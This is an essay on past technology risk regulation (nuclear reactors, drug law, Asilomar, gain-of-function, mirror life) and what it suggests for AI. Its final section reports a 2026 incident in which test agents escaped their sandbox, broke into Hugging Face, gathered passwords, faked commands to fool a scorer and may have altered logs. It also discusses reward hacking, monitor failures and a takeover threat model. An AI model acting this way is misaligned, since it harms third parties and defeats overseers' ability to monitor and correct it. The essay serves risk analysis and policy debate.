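The worst case frightened even the officials who promoted reactors. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Scientists working for the AEC estimated that if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and its emergency cooling and containment also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts, put the probability at around one in a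 million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When it updated the study in the 1960s, the results were worse because reactors had become larger.

Reactor builders bore the burden of proof from the start. To get a licence to run a commercial reactor, they had to give the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reasonable assurance that the public would be safe, a standard well short of proof. Insurers were wary and offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined sum of about $560 million, which was about 8 percent of the damage in the AEC's worst-case estimate.

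Officials hoped that a better calculation would reassure people. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of 60 that spent three years on the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew fault trees, which trace the failure of a system back to the pumps, valves and people that could cause it. They added up the branches that ended in molten fuel and got a meltdown probability of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors then expected by 1980. The team thought most meltdowns would kill nobody. They considered a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteor strike that did.

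Reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a yearly risk above 1.5 percent, which is 300 times the team's figure, so the reassurance rested almost entirely on the team's calculation. The team admitted that nobody could prove they had thought of every way for a core to melt, but their summary sounded much more certain. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the project by the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible and complained of the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979.

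Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 percent. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was about 18 percent. One accident was therefore fairly strong evidence that his figure was too low. His team did well in other respects. They had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. The containment also held, and nobody died. Official inquiries then called for more analysis of this kind, and engineers went on to use it to find weak points in reactors, a better use for it than advertising their safety.

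The worldwide record is worse than the calculations implied. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) counted three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. The high end of the usual estimates, one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, implies about one. The expected number of large releases of radioactivity was about 0.1, but there were two to four. They warned against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never studied. Still, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), nearly all the studies that have checked found that the industry's method greatly underestimates the risk.

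One reason is that analysts usually modelled a single reactor with its surroundings intact. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at Fukushima at once. The plant's operator had calculated three years earlier that a wave there could exceed 15 metres, but had not built defences against one that high.

Nuclear operators learned from accidents. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of costly incidents fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the share that became very expensive did not detectably change. In every period, losses ten times as large were still about a fifth as common. The industry had become better at preventing incidents, but apparently not at keeping them from getting worse. A forecaster who expects AI developers to learn from small failures would need them to learn both to prevent failures and to contain them.

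Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl. Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close all its reactors, and shut the last in 2023. Whether that was wise depends on what replaced them. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming that coal and gas would otherwise have supplied the electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that Germany's closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

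United Nations agencies have projected that Chernobyl could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. On these figures, the German reactors would have had to cause a Chernobyl about every four years to do as much harm as closing them did. The comparison leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who had to leave their homes around Chernobyl, and closing reactors does much less harm in a country that can replace them with wind and solar power. Even so, the engineers seem to have underestimated how often reactors would melt down but still been right that reactors were safer than coal, because even the worst meltdown did limited harm. If they had made the same mistake about an accident that killed everyone, the comparison with coal would not have excused it.

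### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which legally implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. The company's owner denied responsibility, saying that nobody could have foreseen the deaths, although published research had already suggested that the solvent was toxic.

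A bill to strengthen the drug laws, stalled in Congress since 1933, passed in June 1938. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement was weaker than it sounds, because the drug could go on sale if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. The company bore the burden of producing evidence, but the FDA had to object in time to keep the drug off the market.

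Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, faced this deadline in 1960, when the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. She thought the company's evidence of safety was poor. Each time the 60 days ran out, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more evidence, which restarted the clock. Her first specific worry was nerve damage. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The United States had 17 known cases, partly because Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

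Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to show that their drugs worked. Thalidomide was a strange reason to require this, because it was an effective sedative and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a bill about drug prices and misleading claims, but it had stalled until newspapers reported what Kelsey had prevented. The final law did include some measures aimed at the actual failure. It ended the automatic approval of drugs when the regulator didn't object in time, and it made researchers tell patients when a drug was experimental.

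Critics of the 1962 law have argued ever since that it causes deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and that this loss outweighed the savings from keeping out useless drugs. Others replied that fewer new drugs were also being introduced in countries that had not changed their laws. The critics' favourite example was beta blockers, heart drugs that British doctors had years before most American doctors did. But one beta blocker, practolol, damaged the eyes and abdomens of many British patients before its maker withdrew it in the 1970s. Americans avoided this harm because practolol had never been sold in the United States.

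Better evidence comes from a later reform. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which greatly shortened its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The FDA had asked for much the same evidence throughout, so most of this gain came from reviewing it faster. Some of the harm people blame on a burden of proof may instead come from a shortage of reviewers.

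The standard of proof is a separate matter. Researchers have analysed it for drugs using the same arithmetic that sets a threshold for restricting AI. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one, disease by disease. The usual trial design accepts a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they thought regulators should accept about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, they thought 2.5 percent was too lenient.

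Hardly anyone now wants to go back to selling untested drugs, so most of the debate over drug regulation is about speed and standards. That agreement was easier to reach for medicines than it would be for a technology with shared risks. A company can give a drug to a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands, and stop if they fall ill, and one patient's bad reaction doesn't harm anyone else. Proposals to license AI in the same way assume that its dangers can also appear at small scale.

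### Gene research and the meeting at Asilomar

Biologists voluntarily paused some gene research before any accident had happened. In the early 1970s Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and people carried them. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that joined the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA, or that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request.

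About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how gene research should proceed. They concentrated on accidents and set aside deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons. They matched precautions to the suspected danger and didn't ask anyone to prove that an experiment was safe, which nobody could have done. The least risky work could go ahead on an open bench, riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

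Researchers put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work showed that the laboratory strain had trouble surviving in the gut. The NIH began to relax its strict rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission. From 1982, diabetics were injecting human insulin made by bacteria. Nobody has since traced an outbreak to this kind of work.

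James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was baseless. It was mostly a false alarm, though it did little harm to research. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and some tumour research waited several years. The lack of accidents is weak evidence on whether the precautions were needed, because the record would look the same if the danger was small and contained or if there was no danger. The mouse experiments are far more informative. Researchers created a contained version of the feared event and observed the result, so they could test the danger without waiting for an accident.

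### Dangerous viruses

The argument arose again over experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that make viruses more dangerous to study them. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Opponents feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

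Three laboratory mishaps in 2014 helped the opponents of gain-of-function research. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory there sent out a sample of a harmless flu virus that was contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. Nobody fell ill. None of the mishaps came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they showed that even well-run laboratories make mistakes. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review, which only a handful of projects went through.

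The COVID-19 pandemic hardened opinion against such research, although scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. President Trump ordered a new suspension in 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July of the next year. It forbids federal money for work that could produce any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Researchers whose projects come close to being forbidden must submit an assessment of risks and benefits to an independent board, and an institution that fails to report forbidden work can lose its funding for up to five years. Agencies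 have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the new reviews are in place.

Earlier American rules mostly applied to lists of named pathogens. The new one covers any biological agent that could produce the forbidden results, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This closes a gap, because a researcher could make an unlisted microbe dangerous, but the rule's reach depends heavily on what "significant negative societal consequences" means. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads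 slowly and which doctors can treat. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two founding members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board offer a reason why this dispute never ends. They recall many debates in which informed, well-meaning people failed to agree because they valued the risks and benefits differently, so more data would not have helped much. They suggest asking first whether an experiment addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve, though people can argue for a long time about whether a flu experiment does.

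### Mirror life

The answer is easier for mirror life. The molecules of living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that some biologists had hoped to, and that early enthusiasts thought it would be especially safe because it could not interact with ordinary life.

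Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came to the opposite conclusion. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. Many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could find food outside the laboratory. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its 38 members had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped for years to build such an organism.

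The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make them, writing that mirror life should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not think it was enough to add safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, because the bacteria could evolve around a safeguard or someone could remove it. They expected the first mirror bacterium to be at least a decade away. They accepted research on individual mirror molecules, some of which are already used as drugs.

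That standard may be impossible to meet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts convened by the British government in January 2025 noted that people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life is created. Researchers can study some questions more safely, such as how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, and the results might weaken or strengthen the case for a ban. But nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium spreads through a forest without releasing one. The researchers at RAND's *Mirror Life* project conclude that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and dealing with its harms as they appear does not apply.

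Governments have acted quickly on mirror organisms, which don't exist yet. Under a July 2026 policy, the US government will not fund research to create them. A scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high in March, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. But there is no binding global ban, and the American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Scientists also disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium a ban should apply, since the same techniques produce useful medicines.

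Mirror life is the closest of these cases to what critics fear from AI, because the first serious accident might be irreversible. It is also much easier to decide. Nobody makes money from mirror bacteria, and chemists can produce the useful mirror molecules in other ways, so a ban gives up very little. In the earlier formula, B is tiny, so even a small probability of disaster is above the threshold. The potential benefits of powerful AI are far larger and would reach far more people. Someone who supports the ban on mirror life can consistently oppose one on AI, but not by arguing that a technology should never be restricted before it has hurt someone.

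### Technologies people declined to pursue

In 2022 Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, collected counterexamples to the common claim that nobody can stop a useful technology. Her list included human cloning, inherited changes to human genes, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), releasing particles to cool the planet, and a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. After some children in a small vaccine trial in the 1960s developed rheumatic fever, American regulators kept such vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s.

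Grace's examples refute the claim that restraint never happens, but they can't show how often it happens. She went looking for technologies that people had held back, so her list leaves out those that people tried and failed to stop. Some entries may also have been less tempting than they look. Grace herself wondered whether countries had given up certain weapons because they weren't much use. The list also records restraint only up to 2022, and people may still develop a technology they have avoided for decades.

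Her colleagues later studied three cases more closely: cooling the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Each could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars to society, but it was much less clear that any one company or government could have collected that money. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for example, benefits millions of people who will never pay a reactor's owner for it. AI companies expect to be paid directly, and governments hope for military advantage, so restraint in these cases is weak evidence that people would resist AI.

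The studies also describe a pressure on regulators that applies to AI as much as to medicines. Officials who approve something harmful are blamed, while those who hold back something useful seldom are, because the people it would have saved don't know who they are. As a result, officials hold back useful things more often than a fair weighing of harms and benefits would justify. Holding a technology back also slows its improvement. When utilities built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

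### Learning from accidents that people survive

Most of this learning followed accidents that left nearly everyone alive. Sulfanilamide killed about one American in a million, and the rest could press Congress to act. Rohin Shah expects AI to fail in smaller ways first, which fits this history well. But the record of medicines or reactors can't by itself justify the same approach to a system whose first serious accident might leave no one alive to learn from it.

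In these cases, however, specialists often had the relevant knowledge before the accident. Published work had hinted that the solvent in the elixir was poisonous, and the reform bill was already four years old. Rasmussen's team had described accidents like the one at Three Mile Island, and Fukushima's operator had calculated the height of the wave. The accidents mainly gave other people a reason to act.

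This history is limited evidence, because people forget warnings that came to nothing, and in 1960 no one had good evidence that thalidomide damaged embryos. But if people usually need a disaster before they act on what is already known, more research into AI's dangers may not prevent the first disaster, even if it correctly predicts it. Asilomar and the response to mirror life are better precedents, because in both cases scientists acted on an argument before any disaster, and at Asilomar they then tested it. Those scientists would have done the dangerous work themselves, they were few, and they had little to lose by waiting. AI developers also do the dangerous work themselves, but there are many of them and they have more to lose by waiting.

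### Accidents as triggers for bans

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive AI. In one of them, accidents help bring about a ban on extremely powerful AI. An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give rival countries something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused the harm. The three philosophers expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and developers could not have prevented it with a small change to the system. The accidents most likely to change minds are also the least likely to happen, and the very largest would leave nobody to pass a ban. The philosophers add that a near miss might be enough.

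The philosophers' main historical examples are the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, which ended travel by airship, and the reactor accidents. They call it incredible that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear plant from scratch since Three Mile Island, where no one was even injured. That is no longer a fair picture. Two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia entered service, one in July 2023 and the other in 2024. Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) describes them as the first built from scratch in the United States in more than 30 years. Another reactor, Watts Bar 2, opened in 2016, but its construction began in the 1970s, according to POWER's *Vogtle Unit 3 Enters Commercial Operation*. Someone could defend the philosophers' wording by saying that Vogtle already had two older reactors, so the site was not new, but that is a weak defence of a claim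 about whether an accident stopped construction.

Three Mile Island was only one cause of the long gap, and it probably prolonged a decline that was already under way. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose, and they finished many others after 1979. Cost is still a problem. Vogtle's expansion took 11 years and ran billions of dollars over budget, and no other reactor was under construction in the country when it was finished, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation*.

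The three conditions fit some of the other cases. The sulfanilamide deaths had a clear cause and could be prevented by using a different solvent, so they led to testing rather than a ban on liquid medicines. But the size of the harm matters less than the philosophers suggest. Illness in a handful of children held up streptococcus vaccines for decades, and Germany gave up nuclear power over an accident in Japan, whose government has attributed one radiation death to it. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, as Cappelen and his co-authors acknowledge, yet nobody has banned cars or chimneys. A clear cause isn't essential either, if suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 helped bring about the American rules on virus research.

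What people would have to give up seems to matter at least as much. Airship passengers could take an aeroplane and Germans could burn coal, whereas few drivers could manage without a car. A ban on all AI is therefore very unlikely after almost any accident, but a ban on only the most powerful systems is more plausible, because people could keep using the ordinary ones. That ban would still have to last for the thousands of years the philosophers have in mind, and none of the bans in these examples has lasted even a century.

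Vredenburgh agrees that an accident is more likely than calm reflection to produce a ban, but objects to relying on an accident. She imagines a regulator who fears extinction but knows that no party has the votes to ban powerful AI, and so enforces the existing safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident that will rally support. The regulator would be using the people hurt in that accident as a mere means to save others, which many moral views forbid. A regulator who loosened the same rules to help the economy would not be using anyone in this way, at least for those who think it matters morally whether a harm is intended or only foreseen. But then no one would be aiming for an accident, and humanity would have to be lucky enough to get one bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive. With the slow, accumulating dangers she describes, there may be no such accident before the disaster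 itself.

Her objection does not apply to everyone who expects accidents to matter. Cappelen and his co-authors advise people to make use of AI accidents when they happen, which doesn't require anyone to permit them. The two strategies still conflict, since overseers who prevent every small accident also remove the occasion for a ban. A regulator can avoid the moral problem by enforcing the rules strictly and having a stronger law ready in case they fail. The senators who introduced the drug bill in 1933 had it ready to pass when children were later poisoned, though they had not been waiting for that to happen.

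## What AI accidents and deployment records show so far

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it was an accident. People on every side of the argument now cite it.

The harm was small. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power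 grid could have done much more harm.

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounted that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own models. It traced the attack to them on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

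### The warnings before July

Rohin Shah and others who expect AI to stay under control think systems will fail in small ways first and people will learn from those failures. Small failures did come first. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages it should not have been able to send, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed one hole, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the earlier messages meant.

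A commenter in the 2019 forum thread had anticipated the objection that developers would treat the symptoms of a failure and not its cause, which is what OpenAI did in early July. It responded far more seriously once the failure was public, pausing some training, putting its largest planned training run on hold and beginning to require monitoring in tests of its strongest models. Several safety experts had told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the models seemed to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI therefore learned from a failure that people survived, but it learned much less from failures that only its staff knew about.

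In judging a near miss, the number of barriers that failed matters more than the damage. Here the isolation failed, the alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the test, and the repair in early July did not hold. The harm stayed small partly by luck, because the agents were looking for information about a test and had no use for data such as a hospital's records. But OpenAI had reduced its usual protections for the test, so the failure of these barriers is weaker evidence about the products it sells.

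### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also said the safeguards on its products would have flagged what the models did. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well models could exploit weaknesses in software, so it ran the test without many of the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers it uses for customers. It also did not use its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, although it used that monitoring for most of its internal coding work.

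Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the surrounding computers in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

These results are a good reason not to assume that released products fail as often as the models under test did. The monitoring result is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI had improved the monitors in its review using what it had learned from this incident, and a monitor usually does better on a failure its designers have already studied. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after the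 most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures. If safeguards cut the rate of attempted break-outs from one run in ten to one in 1,000, a company that runs a million agents should still expect 1,000 attempts. The harm might not fall in proportion either, because the agents in July built on one another's discoveries. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. With a hundredth as many offenders, the group might never have formed. But if one agent's discovery can equip all the others, a low rate of first discoveries gives much less protection.

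Security specialists disagree about how avoidable the break-in was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that such isolated test environments, called sandboxes, are notoriously insecure, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company patches each escape but can't patch everything a creative model might try. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat as agents improve. Physically disconnecting the test systems from the internet would probably have stopped the July attack, since the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, but this approach is much less help with products that people buy to act for them online.

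### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. The summary that he and Wiblin published with the text of the lectures says the July incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

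The argument begins with training, where developers reward models for high scores, which models can sometimes get by cheating. A model that has learned to cheat scores higher if nobody catches it, so it may also learn to hide the cheating. The surest way to get a good score is to control whatever awards it. A system capable enough to take that control would have to stop people from correcting the score, and therefore from correcting the system, even if it hated no one.

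The outside investigation supports the earlier steps. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work on its premises for a total of six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents expected it to check whether they had solved the problems in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Early news stories had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but according to the investigators, the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of making contact with one another.

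*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) gives the personal view of one of the investigators. She had expected a few separate escapes but found a large group of agents working together. In about 7 percent of the records she studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but incident investigators rely on the same records. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so she could not rule out that agents later altered the records of their earlier actions.

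Christiano told reporters that the incident and similar events had caused very small-scale harms, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. But he worries about the same failure in stronger systems. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI* reports that he asked in his first lecture what would happen if it occurred with the AI of 2028. He believes there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly an even chance of one if developers build as fast as they can. He puts the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He admits that no quantitative model or class of similar events supports these figures.

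Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says many people will doubt the claim that an incident like the one in July could grow until nobody could reverse it. He mostly shares Christiano's fears but lists several ways an incident might not grow that far. A system might stop seeking control once it got its reward, or hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time. The July incident can't settle this. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, but OpenAI then began shutting the tests down, so nobody saw what the agents would have done with that control.

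Before the shutdown, some of the agents set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group, which looks like an early form of the missing ambition. Others read the messages, described the plan as unethical and refused to join in. Their refusals show that some of the models' training against such behaviour survived, but the refusals did not stop the attack.

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This is hard to interpret, because the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. To keep control, the agents would have had to defeat people who knew about them and were trying to shut them down, which they did not have to do in July. But the change over those six months was large, and she expects the next change to be large too.

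### The Breakthrough Journal's reading

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two critics of environmental doom-saying, finds little evidence that the agents in the same incident were acting on a will of their own. It attributes their behaviour to their training, which had rewarded undetected cheating, and to the conditions of the test. OpenAI gave the models impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, and put them in a badly secured environment with the usual safeguards turned off. The essay compares such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to learn where it fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models that run under reasonable safeguards.

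OpenAI's findings support much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

Christiano gives almost the same explanation, so the two sides disagree more about its implications than about the cause. Whether a model has a will matters less than the essay suggests. A model that hides its tracks because hiding raised its score in training hides them just as well as one with its own motives, and the company it breaks into suffers the same harm. The writers accept part of this, since they say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

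The comparison with test flights fairly describes the purpose of the tests, but engineers try to keep a prototype away from people who haven't agreed to take part, and Hugging Face had not agreed. The writers also say that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits. That may be too strong. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different model, deployed inside the company, after that model got out of its sandbox. But that model was not a commercial product either, so the writers' narrower claim about commercial models stands.

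Much of the demonstration that the software manager asked for in 2015 now exists. But the essay suggests that one contained loss of control, the case raised in the 2023 question, would not always change a sceptic's mind.

### What could separate the readings

If OpenAI is right, companies that extend their production safeguards to internal tests should have fewer such incidents and stop them sooner, even as the models improve. Christiano's account implies that cheating will become more ambitious and harder to detect, and that penalising it will sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. If the Breakthrough writers are right, the problems should stay confined to tests and poorly secured systems, and better rewards and ordinary security should fix most of them.

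Some of the evidence since July fits all three. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, but the companies might share a dangerous training method or just weak security habits. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano has also cited a British government test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude tried to slip malicious code into a public software package.

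Repeating the same test on each new model, with the same safeguards, would be more informative. The results would support OpenAI's reading if the rate of attempted break-outs stayed low while the models became much more capable, and Christiano's if the rate rose or attempts got past the monitors. They would be useful only if the models could not distinguish the test from real use.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes another kind of experiment, requested by METR, the research group that employs two of the three outside investigators. Developers would remove particular parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. If the break-outs disappeared once developers removed the episodes that rewarded cheating, the Breakthrough writers would have good reason to call the fault fixable. If models trained without those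 episodes cheated in some new way, Christiano could say that the fault lay in training for scores at all.

Cotra predicts that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. People can only partly check this prediction, because agents may have this ability without using it, and a successful operation would be hard to find. Discovering one would be strong evidence for her prediction, but failing to find one would mean little unless the people looking had thorough access. The Breakthrough writers' claim is easier to test, since one clear case of a released model doing serious damage under its normal safeguards would count heavily against it.

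### A measured rate

Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. The analysis covered more than 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but a difference this large would remain even with considerable error in the comparison.

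Injury crashes are common enough that researchers can estimate the reduction by counting them, without relying on a theory of how the cars work or on anyone's prior beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance. An 82 percent reduction leaves 180, and chance alone would seldom move that number by more than about 26 either way, so the true reduction would probably be between 79 and 85 percent.

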